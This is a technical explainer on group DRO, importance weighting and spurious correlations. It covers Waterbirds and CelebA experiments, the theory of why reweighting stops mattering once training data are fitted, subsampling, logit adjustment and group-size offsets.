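One epoch on Waterbirds is only 38 steps, too few for the group weights to move far unless their step size is large. The early-stopping result there may therefore come more from balanced sampling than from the changing weights. Sagawa and colleagues caution that early stopping is hard to study rigorously, partly because the group losses haven't settled when training ends.

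### Is it really memorization?

Good training accuracy and poor test accuracy suggest memorization, but they don't show how the network fits the small groups. Idrissi and colleagues show this in a small example. They give a linear classifier one real feature that determines the label almost perfectly, one spurious feature that matches the label in 90% of training examples, and 1,200 noise features. The classifier learns the spurious feature faster than the real one because the spurious feature has a larger scale.

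A classifier trained with ERM uses the spurious feature for 90% of the training examples and the noise for the rest. There are so many noise features that some combination of them happens to identify each remaining example. New examples have new noise, so what the classifier learned about the small groups doesn't help it classify new members of those groups. Using the real feature alone would have given an error rate of around one in 100 billion.

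The evidence is less direct in deep networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small portion of a network's neurons is responsible for much of its accuracy on minority examples. Interfering with these neurons substantially lowered accuracy on minority groups but had little effect on majority groups.

*FairDropout* (2025) looked for the neurons most critical to each example's prediction. Changing the prediction took fewer neurons for minority examples than for others. Removing a minority example's critical neurons also reduced worst-group training accuracy less, as one would expect if those neurons store that example in particular. The removal improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

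Still, some of what a network learns from a small group can generalize. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group test accuracy was 6.7% after one epoch and 60.0% after 300, so the extra training must have taught the network something about waterbirds on land that applies to new images. On MultiNLI, by contrast, training for 20 epochs instead of 3 raised ERM's worst-group training accuracy by 21 points but left its test accuracy about the same.

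### Later tests of these settings

Newer experiments support tuning regularization, but the gains are often smaller and depend on the other settings. *Elastic Representation* (2025) tested ERM with an $\ell_2$ penalty and no group weights, and found worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on Waterbirds but only 44.8% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is far above the 21.3% of Sagawa and colleagues, so a penalty doesn't always hurt ERM as badly as it did in their experiment. A penalty without group weights seems to fail more consistently on CelebA.

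*Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) varied both the regularization penalty and the learning rate, training small classifiers on fixed image features and averaging the results over four datasets. At a learning rate of 0.0001, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2%. At 0.001, the same change lowered it from 58.3% to 49.3%. The gain is less than twice the spread between repeated runs, but the loss is larger. Testing penalties at only one learning rate could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether regularization helps.

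*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) reran Waterbirds with one fixed training recipe for all methods and found that early stopping made little difference. Choosing the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy, instead of the final model, added at most 1.4 points, because performance deteriorated much less late in training with this recipe. A version of group DRO that recomputes the group weights for each batch reached 79.7% at the end of training, compared with 76.6% for ERM. The usual group DRO algorithm scored about two points higher than that version.

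The MultiNLI result doesn't rule out stronger penalties for text in general. *STaR-DRO* trained a Llama model with a variant of group DRO, and raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss in all nine groups. The range of losses across groups went from about 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

A smaller network is another way to limit memorization, though the benefit depends on how training balances the groups. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that increasing model size raised worst-group error with importance weighting but lowered it with subsampling.

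The hardest test comes from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of its datasets had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group. The researchers also applied group DRO to networks that ERM had already trained, most of which classified every training image correctly. They tried penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 with a learning rate of 0.0001, and 0.1, the value Sagawa and colleagues had used for CelebA, generally worked best.

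Group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy in eight of the nine dataset versions, but by very different amounts. On synthetic images of squares, where background brightness was the spurious attribute, accuracy rose from 1.8% to 50.3%. On one version of the CelebA hair-color task, it rose only from 38.2% to 39.4%. The best validation result typically came after several hundred epochs, and some runs needed more than a thousand.

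The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to starting with tiny losses, which give group DRO almost no gradient to act on. The penalty then has to undo the old fit, which is slow. At these settings, with batches of 128, the penalty would take about 1,000 epochs to halve a weight that gets no gradient from the loss. It therefore seems better to use group DRO and a strong penalty from the start than to add them to a network that has already memorized the data.

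### Reading the curves for each group

Plotting each group's training and validation accuracy after every epoch shows whether the network is memorizing or underfitting, which test accuracy alone can't show. On CelebA, ERM's test accuracy on the worst group, blond men, was 41.1% with standard settings and 37.8% with a strong penalty. Training accuracy on that group was 99.9% with standard settings and 40.4% with the strong penalty. The first network fit the training images of blond men but didn't generalize well to new ones, while the second underfit even the training images.

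If a group's training accuracy is near 100% and its validation accuracy is much lower, the network is probably memorizing that group's examples. Raising the group's weight will do little, because its training loss is already close to zero. A stronger regularization penalty, fewer epochs or more examples from the group are better options.

If both accuracies are low, the network is underfitting the group. Under ERM, this usually means training improved the average at the group's expense, and switching to group DRO should help. Under group DRO, it suggests the penalty is too strong, training was too short, or the group is hard or has wrong labels. If both accuracies are low for every group, the penalty and the length of training are the first things to check.

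The reproducibility study has clear examples of both. The network trained on squares had a worst-group accuracy of 100% in training and 1.8% on the test set. A network that classified microscope images of ovarian follicles, with follicle size as the spurious attribute, had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% in training and 48.1% on the test set. Group DRO raised its worst-group test accuracy to 66.7%.

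In many cases, a strong penalty narrows the gap between training and test accuracy without closing it. With group DRO on Waterbirds, it reduced the gap for waterbirds on land from 23 points to 15.4, while the gap for landbirds on land was 1.0 point. Test accuracy on waterbirds on land was 84.6%, so the network must still have fitted all 56 of that group's training images. Group adjustments address such unequal gaps by pushing training to reach a lower loss on small groups.

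Training accuracy can also be misleading early in training. In the early-stopping runs on Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 74.2% in training but 86.0% on the test set. The training figure was probably lower because it averages over the whole epoch, including the first batches, when the network had learned very little. Measuring training accuracy again at the end of the epoch, with the weights fixed and dropout switched off, makes the two numbers comparable.

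It also helps to plot the losses, which keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%. If a group's validation loss rises while its training loss is still falling, the network is becoming more confident in its mistakes on new examples, even if validation accuracy hasn't dropped yet.

All of this requires enough validation examples in each group. Most datasets in the reproducibility study had two validation images per minority group, so the measured accuracy for such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. That is too coarse to tell whether a network has memorized the group's eight training images or learned what they have in common.

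## Why reweighting loses its effect once the training data are fitted

A model that fits every training example no longer has to trade accuracy on one group's examples for accuracy on another's, so the weights on those examples may stop affecting its predictions. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with importance weighting, which fixes the weights in advance. Even when one class counted 256 times as much as the other, the weights had almost no lasting effect on an unregularized network. Later theory explains why and extends the result to weights that change during training, as in group DRO.

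### Weights of 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They tried 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256 in powers of two. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs and repeated every run from nine random starting points. They then recorded the share of images each network classified as dogs, which should rise with the weight on dogs if the weights matter.

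Early in training, the weighting affected the share of images classified as dogs. The differences then shrank, and by the end there was no clear relation between the weighting and that share. This was true of the cat and dog test images, of images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes and of random noise. Networks trained with different weightings also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of the nine random starts under a single weighting. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the label for each weighting was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. Still, the weighting can't have mattered much more than the random start.

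The weights had no meaningful effect even when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. No classifier could then correctly predict the label of every new example, but the network could still fit the training set.

Removing training data had a lasting effect, unlike weighting the loss. Discarding part of one class made the network predict the other class more often, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance.

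An $\ell_2$ penalty of 0.001 preserved part of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. A residual network with batch normalization also kept some of the effect after 1,000 epochs, and removing the normalization eliminated it. The experiments did not establish why. With the $\ell_2$ penalty, the influence of a given weight depends on the penalty's strength, and someone who wants a group to count ten times as much has no obvious way to choose that strength.

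The effect of reweighting can take a long time to fade. With BERT on a paraphrase-detection task, the effect of the more extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to stabilize, but practitioners usually fine-tune this model for only three or four.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with three random starts and weights up to 128:1. The networks' predictions converged after about 230 epochs. An $\ell_2$ penalty again preserved some of the effect of weighting, but dropout did not. When the training data were imbalanced, weighting failed to correct the imbalance even with the penalty.

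Both experiments weighted classes, not combinations of label and attribute. The theory covers any weights on the training examples.

### A proof for linear models

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that trains on a weighted sum of example losses, whether the weights stay fixed or change. Group DRO is one of these methods, and it gives each example in group $g$ a weight of $q_g/n_g$.

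Take a linear model $f(x) = \theta\cdot x$ with the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$ and linearly independent inputs, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. A gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\bigl(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i - y_i\bigr)\,x_i.$$

The weights change how far each step goes along each input, but every step is still a sum of multiples of the inputs. The total movement $\theta^{(t)} - \theta^{(0)}$ therefore stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all such sums.

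Only one solution that fits all the data is reachable in this way. If there were two, their difference $v$ would lie in the span of the training inputs, because each solution differs from the initial weights by a vector in that span. Both solutions would give the same predictions on the training inputs, so $v\cdot x_i = 0$ for every $i$. Then $v$ would be orthogonal to every vector in the span, including itself, so $v = 0$. Linear independence of the training inputs guarantees that such a solution exists.

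So if the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must approach this one solution, which depends on the data and the starting point but not on the weights. Zhai and colleagues also prove that the loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and every weight settles at a value above zero.

A small example has inputs $x_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $x_2 = (1,0,1)$ with targets 1 and −1. If the parameters start at zero, they always have the form $a x_1 + b x_2 = (a+b,\ a,\ b)$. Fitting both targets requires $2a + b = 1$ and $a + 2b = -1$, so $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and $\theta = (0, 1, -1)$. The parameters $(c,\ 1-c,\ -1-c)$ also fit the data for any nonzero $c$, but reaching them requires moving along $(1,-1,-1)$. That direction is orthogonal to both inputs, so no weighting can reach them.

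The table shows training with a learning rate of 0.5, first with equal weights of 0.5 and then with weights of 0.9 on $x_1$ and 0.1 on $x_2$.

| Steps | Parameters, equal weights | Parameters, unequal weights | Prediction for $x_2$, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.25, −0.25) | (0.40, 0.45, −0.05) | 0.35 |
| 10 | (0, 0.94, −0.94) | (0.22, 0.74, −0.52) | −0.30 |
| 50 | (0, 1.00, −1.00) | (0.01, 0.99, −0.98) | −0.97 |
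| 100 | (0, 1.00, −1.00) | (0.00, 1.00, −1.00) | −1.00 |

After one step, the model with unequal weights predicts the wrong sign for $x_2$. After 100 steps, the two models are the same to two decimal places, so the weights changed the path and speed of training but not the solution it reached.

Even a tiny positive weight on $x_2$ would eventually lead to the same solution as equal weights, but a weight of zero removes the example and leads to a different solution. The parameters can then move only along $x_1$ and end at $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which predicts 0.5 for $x_2$.

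Changing the weights during training doesn't affect the argument, since each update is still a sum of multiples of the inputs. Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The group weights settled above zero, as the proof requires. They depend on the sum of past losses, and this sum stays finite when the losses shrink fast enough.

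### Classification and the maximum margin

With labels of 1 and −1, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$. It is always above zero, so training can keep lowering the loss of a linear classifier that already separates the classes by making its parameters larger. The parameters never converge, but their direction can still converge, and the direction alone determines the predicted class.

For a direction $u$ of length one, the margin of an example is $y_i\,(u\cdot x_i)$, its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side. The maximum-margin classifier makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible:

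$$\hat u = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(u\cdot x_i).$$

No weights appear in this formula. Earlier work had shown that ordinary training on separable data converges to this direction. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the same for any fixed positive weights. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training but converge to positive values.

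To see why the weights drop out, let $s$ be the length of the parameter vector and $m_i$ the margin of example $i$. For large $s$, the weighted loss on the example is about

$$q_i\,e^{-s m_i} = e^{-s\,(m_i - \log q_i / s)}.$$

The weight has the same effect as changing the margin by $\log q_i / s$, which shrinks as the parameters grow.

Suppose the boundary lies between one example from each class, at distances $m_1$ and $m_2$ that add up to 2. The weighted loss is lowest when $m_1 - m_2 = \log(q_1/q_2)/s$. With weights of 256:1 and $s = 5$, the distances are 1.55 and 0.45, so the boundary is much closer to the example with the lower weight. At $s = 50$ the distances are 1.06 and 0.94, and at $s = 500$ they are almost equal.

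This also explains the results with regularization. An $\ell_2$ penalty stops $s$ from growing and so preserves part of the shift, whereas dropout does not limit $s$. Byrd and Lipton offer the same explanation for their experiments.

Convergence is very slow, however. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the maximum-margin direction that shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so it takes a million steps to fall to half its value at 1,000 steps. The weights affect the bound's constant, which is smaller when they favor the examples closest to the boundary. Such weights can therefore speed up training for a long time, even though they don't change the limit.

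For group DRO with the logistic loss, some group weights may not converge to positive values. The loss on separable data typically falls like $1/t$, so the sum of the losses grows without limit. If a group's loss falls faster, its sum can be finite. Its weight then goes to zero and the theorem no longer applies. Training may still converge to the same classifier, because the weight moves towards the groups with the smallest margins, and those groups determine the maximum-margin classifier.

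### Very wide networks and weak penalties

The span argument extends to neural networks that are wide enough to behave like linear models. The parameters of a very wide network can stay so close to their starting values $\theta_0$ during training that

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$, with the gradients at the starting point as fixed features. If these gradients are linearly independent across the training examples, only one reachable solution fits the data.

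Zhai and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks with the squared loss. After unlimited training from the same starting point, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network of width $w$ differ by at most order $w^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound requires a network 16 times as wide. The hard part of the proof is showing that the linear approximation holds throughout training, even as the weights change. There is no matching result for the unregularized logistic loss, because the network's parameters grow without limit and leave the region where the approximation works.

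Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ makes the solution depend on the weights given to the training examples, but a weak penalty changes little. If the average training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the predictions are within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of those from unregularized ERM, apart from a finite-width error term.

The square root comes from the squared loss, since an average loss of $\varepsilon$ allows prediction errors of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For a linear model with $n$ examples, the distance between the two parameter vectors is at most $\sqrt{2n\varepsilon/\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between inputs. In the example with two inputs, this bound is $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. With many similar images, $\lambda_{\min}$ can be tiny, so the training loss may have to be extremely low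 for the bound to be useful.

In the experiment with six digits, all three methods still reached the same solution with a penalty of $\mu = 0.1$. Raising $\mu$ to 10 kept the training loss above zero, and the solutions differed. In practice, group DRO also needs a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit.

The guarantee for the logistic loss is weaker. A very wide network with a penalty agrees with the maximum-margin version of its linear approximation on inputs where that version's output exceeds a constant times $1/\sqrt{-\log 2\varepsilon}$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers this threshold by only about a third. The result therefore does not rule out an effect of the weights on inputs near the boundary, where many examples from small groups may lie.

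A penalty that lets the weights matter can also do harm. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies unweighted linear regression. With enough data and no penalty, the model does not rely on the spurious feature on average. Adding a penalty makes the model rely on it, and the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where strengthening the penalty increases this reliance. Tuning the penalty for average performance could therefore make a model rely more on a spurious feature such as the background. This fits the finding of Sagawa and colleagues that a strong penalty made ERM worse on the smallest Waterbirds group.

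### Which premises real networks break

These results for networks assume nearly infinite width, very long training and, without a regularization penalty, example weights that settle above zero. Early stopping breaks the assumption about training length. Sagawa and colleagues got their best group DRO results on Waterbirds and CelebA after one epoch, when reweighting can still make a large difference.

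In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain what the weights do at this stage. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, using 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, the network had improved evenly on all four digits by step 70.

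Their mathematical model replaces the network with a product of two matrices and uses the squared loss. Each distinction between classes has a strength $\sigma$, and the model takes time proportional to $1/\sigma$ to learn it. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, the distinctions among common classes are $\sqrt R$ times as strong as those among rare classes, so the model learns the rare ones $\sqrt R$ times more slowly. With $R = 10$, they take about 3.2 times as long. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size remove this delay, but the model reaches the same final solution with or without them.

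*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) uses error bounds to reach a compatible conclusion. Reweighting ties the training loss more closely to the error on the whole population, but training without reweighting can sometimes compensate if it runs long enough to drive the loss lower.

Fine-tuned networks usually break the assumption about width as well. ResNet50 and BERT have finite width, start from pretrained parameters, and lack the fully connected architecture in the theorem. Their features can also change during training, while the linear approximation keeps them fixed. Fine-tuning for only a few epochs breaks the assumption about training length too.

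A real network can reach perfect training accuracy without meeting the theorem's assumptions. On Waterbirds, group DRO beat ERM by 17 points with standard settings. The theory predicts almost no gap in its limit, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed there.

Whether the assumption about the weights holds depends on the method. Importance weighting meets it by definition. CVaR DRO can violate it by giving easy examples a weight of zero, and group DRO may violate it when it is used with the logistic loss.

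Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the limits on width and training length, but reply that early stopping has not produced significant gains over ERM in most real applications. *Contextures* (2025) goes further, stating that generalized reweighting cannot improve over ERM. This claim is too strong for networks in general, because the successful group DRO runs with early stopping or strong penalties never reach the limit the theorems describe.

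### Why larger models can do worse on small groups

Equivalence with ERM is harmful because ERM often produces a solution that doesn't work for every group. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* examines why by varying model size while keeping inverse-frequency weights.

On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. Wider networks reached zero training error, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The best model used 90 of these combinations and had a worst-group test error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%. On both datasets, average test error fell as models got larger.

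The proposed explanation is that large models tend to learn solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. In a linear classifier with many noise features, like the one Idrissi and colleagues used, each memorized example increases the norm of the parameter vector.

Maximizing the margin is equivalent to choosing the shortest parameter vector that gives $y_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i) \ge 1$ on every example. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the $n_{\min}$ examples where that feature is misleading. One that uses a noisier real feature has to memorize some fraction of all $n$ examples. Their squared lengths satisfy

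$$\lVert\theta_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,n_{\min}, \qquad \lVert\theta_{\text{real}}\rVert^2 \ge c_3\,n$$

for some positive constants. If $n_{\min}$ is small enough compared with $n$, the spurious feature gives the shorter vector.

As a rough illustration, the background is misleading for 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. If the features describing the bird were misleading for 10% of the images, a model relying on them would have to memorize about 480, twice as many as a model relying on the background. The model relying on the background would still fail on new waterbirds on land. A small model can't memorize the 240 exceptions, so when they are heavily weighted it has to rely on the features describing the bird.

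Subsampling to 56 images per group changes this comparison. The background is then misleading for 112 of the remaining 224 images, and the bird for about 22, so the model that uses the bird has far fewer images to memorize than the one that uses the background. Reweighting can't achieve this, because a model that fits all the training data must still fit all 240 exceptions, whatever their weights.

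Simulations support this account. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, small models reached a worst-group error of 28.5% and very large ones about 55%. The largest models did best when the groups were equal in size, and also when noise replaced the spurious feature.

The formal theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two-thirds for large models. It assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, a more extreme imbalance than the ratio of about 19 on Waterbirds. Under comparable conditions, small models trained with weights and unlimited data have a worst-group error below a quarter.

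A large network trained on a subsample of only 3.4% of the CelebA training data had a lower worst-group error than the best small network trained with reweighting.

### Discarding data and the tails of the distribution

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives another explanation, which doesn't require a model to memorize examples through noise. It analyses the classifier that training selects, which is the one with the maximum margin. Standard learning theory can't explain the benefit of subsampling, because its bounds cover the worst classifier that fits the data, and removing data only allows more classifiers to fit.

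In one dimension, the maximum-margin classifier's boundary lies halfway between the closest training examples of the two classes. Suppose both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and one has 10,000 examples while the other has 100. The most extreme example in a given direction is on average about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean in the large class and 2.5 in the small one. This difference shifts the boundary an average of about 0.67 standard deviations from the midpoint between the class means towards the small class. Reducing the large class to 100 examples removes this shift on average.

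The benefit of subsampling depends on the shape of the distribution. A uniform distribution has a fixed endpoint, and samples of 100 and 10,000 examples both come close to it. Subsampling therefore hardly moves the boundary and does not bring this benefit.

When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the boundary turns instead of shifting. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that ERM converges to a classifier that uses the spurious feature if the extremes of the large groups reach beyond those of the small groups by more than about twice the strength of the spurious feature. When the groups are equal in size, ERM converges to the classifier that uses only the real feature.

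They also reduced a trained ResNet50's features to four dimensions and fitted a linear classifier to them. Balancing the data still greatly improved worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA, so the benefit doesn't depend on having thousands of features for memorization. The evidence that tails are the cause is weaker, because the experiment did not vary the tails. Histograms of the features showed only that the groups are not uniform.

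### When the classifier can't fit the data

Weights keep their effect if the model is too small to separate the training data. This is often the case in last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's features and refits only the final layer, usually on data the network hasn't seen. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weighting works in this setting but that the usual weights are too small.

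They analyse two normally distributed classes with $d$ features, $n$ examples and the squared loss. Let $\pi$ be the share of the smaller class and $\delta = d/n$. The usual weight on the smaller class is the class ratio $r = (1-\pi)/\pi$. The weight that gives both classes the same error is

$$\tilde\rho = r + (r - 1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

If the smaller class makes up 20% of the data ($\pi = 0.2$) and there are five examples per feature ($\delta = 0.2$), the class ratio is 4 but the formula gives a weight of 7. With unlimited data, $\delta$ goes to zero and the weight equals the class ratio. If $\delta$ is $2\pi$ or more, no finite weight can equalize the errors.

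Subsampling is worse here because it leaves fewer examples for the same number of features. In the same example, with class means two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the formulas give an error of 5.5% for the best weighting and 9.1% for subsampling. The advantage of discarding data therefore depends on whether the model can fit all its training data.

On real images, the calculated weight only roughly matched the best one. It depends on an effective number of features, which Stromberg and colleagues had to estimate. The calculated weight helped most when the retraining set was very small, such as 20 images.

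Other recent theory suggests class weights often do little more than move the decision threshold. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification*, prove that weighted and unweighted training give the same performance, apart from a threshold shift, when model complexity grows with the sample size. In an experiment with logistic regression, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) found that reweighting gave predictions close to those of the unweighted model with a different intercept.

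A threshold shift can correct an imbalance between classes, but it can't remove a spurious correlation. The two smallest Waterbirds groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, have opposite labels, so predicting "waterbird" more readily would reduce the error on the first group but increase it on the second. Reducing both errors requires a model that relies less on the background.

### Losses that preserve the effect of weights

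If the final solution depends only on the data and the starting point, reweighting can't change it, but more data or better pretraining can. In the example with two inputs, starting from $(1,0,0)$ instead of zero leads to $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, -\tfrac43)$. Another option is to change the loss so that the final solution depends on the weights or the groups.

One such loss has a polynomial tail. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the prediction becomes more confident, which is why the effect of a weight shrinks to $\log q_i/s$. Zhai and colleagues describe an alternative that, for $y f(x)$ above some value $\beta$, equals

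$$\frac{1}{\bigl[y f(x) - (\beta - 1)\bigr]^{\alpha}}.$$

For large parameters, the weighted loss on an example is about $q_i/(s m_i)^\alpha$. The length $s$ now scales every example's loss by the same factor, so it no longer reduces the influence of the weights. For a boundary between one example from each class, the distances that minimize the loss satisfy

$$\frac{m_1}{m_2} = \Bigl(\frac{q_1}{q_2}\Bigr)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

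With weights of 256:1, the ratio is 16 when $\alpha = 1$ and 4 when $\alpha = 3$, however long training continues. The same weights therefore have more influence when the tail of the loss decays more slowly. The original result covered linear classifiers with fixed weights, and Zhai and colleagues note that their theorem extends it to weights that change during training but converge to positive values.

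Logit adjustment changes the classifier's output before the loss is computed, so that training requires larger margins for small groups. The logit is the raw output $f(x)$, before conversion to a probability. One version subtracts a constant from the correct class's logit. In 2019, Cao and colleagues proposed making this constant proportional to $n_g^{-1/4}$, which would make the adjustment for the 56 waterbirds on land about 2.8 times the one for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

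Subtracting a constant $\Delta$ from $s m$ changes an example's loss from about $e^{-s m}$ to $e^{\Delta}e^{-s m}$, which is the same as multiplying the example's weight by $e^\Delta$. The effect therefore also fades as the parameters grow. It can last only if early stopping, a penalty or some other constraint limits the parameters' size.

Multiplying the logit works better because the factor scales the margin itself, so growing parameters don't cancel it. If the training loss uses $\Delta_g f(x)$, with a smaller $\Delta_g$ for small groups, an example's loss is about $e^{-s\Delta_g m}$. With a factor of 0.5 for one example and 1 for the other, their distances to the boundary approach 1.33 and 0.67, respectively. Kini and colleagues combined additive and multiplicative adjustments in their 2021 vector scaling loss and showed that only the multiplicative one affects the final direction.

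A larger margin for a small group leaves room for new examples that lie further out than the few in the training set. It also makes the group harder to memorize, which weakens the model's tendency to rely on the spurious feature. The factors that set the margins still need tuning, since too large a margin for one group can push the boundary into another. As with group DRO, only training requires group labels.

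## Correcting for groups that are smaller or noisier

The group with the highest training loss is not always the one that most needs training. A small group can have a low training loss and still do badly on new data, while a group with many wrong labels can have a high loss that no amount of training will remove. Both problems have the same kind of correction, an offset $a_g$ that is added to each group's loss before the groups are compared:

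$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \bigl[\hat R_g(\theta) + a_g\bigr].$$

A positive offset $a_g$ gives a group more priority in training, and a negative one gives it less. The offset doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it leaves the gradient of each group's loss unchanged. It affects training only through the weight update, which uses $\ell + a_g$ instead of $\ell$.

### Positive offsets for small groups

Even with a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, group DRO had a much larger generalization gap on the smallest Waterbirds group than on the largest. Ideally, $a_g$ would equal the group's generalization gap, so that training would minimize the worst test loss. Nobody knows these gaps during training, so Sagawa and colleagues use a simple stand-in, the group adjustment

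$$a_g = \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

The square root comes from standard generalization bounds, which shrink at this rate as the data grow. The constant $C$ represents the model's capacity to overfit, and in practice it is one more setting to tune.

| Group | Training images | Offset, $C = 2$ | Offset, $C = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.062 | 0.123 |
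| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.147 | 0.295 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.267 | 0.535 |

With $C = 2$, the offsets of the smallest and largest groups differ by 0.233. If landbirds on land have a training loss of 0.30, waterbirds on land keep gaining weight relative to that group until their loss is below 0.067. The same offsets would not affect training in ERM because they only add a constant to the average loss.

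Sagawa and colleagues tried whole-number values of $C$ from 0 to 5, and 2 gave the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group error by more than a third, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy hardly changed (93.5% to 93.4%). They point out that the penalty had already made the gaps on CelebA more even. CelebA's groups are also larger. The smallest has 1,387 images, so with $C = 2$ no two offsets differ by more than 0.054.

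Too large a $C$ harms the large groups because it lets their losses stay high. With $C = 4$, the average loss on landbirds on land could reach 0.467 before that group counted as worse than waterbirds on land, if the network fit the waterbirds on land perfectly. A network that gave the right answer a probability of 63% on every image would have that loss. At a $C$ of about 6, the probability could fall to 50%, no better than a coin toss, before the largest group took priority. In the experiments, $C = 4$ already improved the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

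The offsets also keep changing the group weights after the network has memorized the training set. If every training loss is zero, $C = 2$ and the step size for the group weights is 0.01, the weight of waterbirds on land doubles relative to that of landbirds on water about every 580 updates, although the network has nothing left to learn from either group. The adjustment therefore makes most sense with regularization strong enough to keep the training losses well above zero.

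The formula only roughly predicts the gaps between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds, it makes the smallest group's offset 7.9 times the largest group's, but the measured gaps differed by a factor of about 15. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) tuned $C$ on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI but set it to zero on their other datasets, because tuning it brought no large improvement on many of them.

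A model's accuracy on a group also depends on more than the group's size. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with normally distributed features in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. Its accuracy depends on both the groups' proportions and how well each feature separates its two values. In one setting, balanced training data gave an accuracy of 92.1%, averaged over the groups. A tenth of the proportions they tried gave at least 91.8%, including some that were far from balanced. The analysis leaves out the extra overfitting in small groups, but it is another reason to choose $C$ on validation data.

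### Loss that no model can remove

Suppose that a random fifth of the labels in group A are wrong and all the labels in group B are right. With two classes, the best a model can do on A without memorizing is to give the true class a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is then

$$-0.8\log 0.8 - 0.2\log 0.2 \approx 0.50.$$

Suppose the network has reached this loss on A. Its loss on B is 0.40, and further training could lower that to 0.10 without raising its loss on A.

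Group A has the higher loss, so its weight grows. With a step size of 0.1 and equal starting weights, A has 99.3% of the weight after 500 updates. The extra weight doesn't lower A's loss, because the average gradient on A is already zero, and B's gradient gets about 1/75 of the weight it would have if the groups were weighted equally. Lowering the loss on B doesn't improve the objective either, since the worst-group loss is 0.50 whether the loss on B is 0.10 or 0.50.

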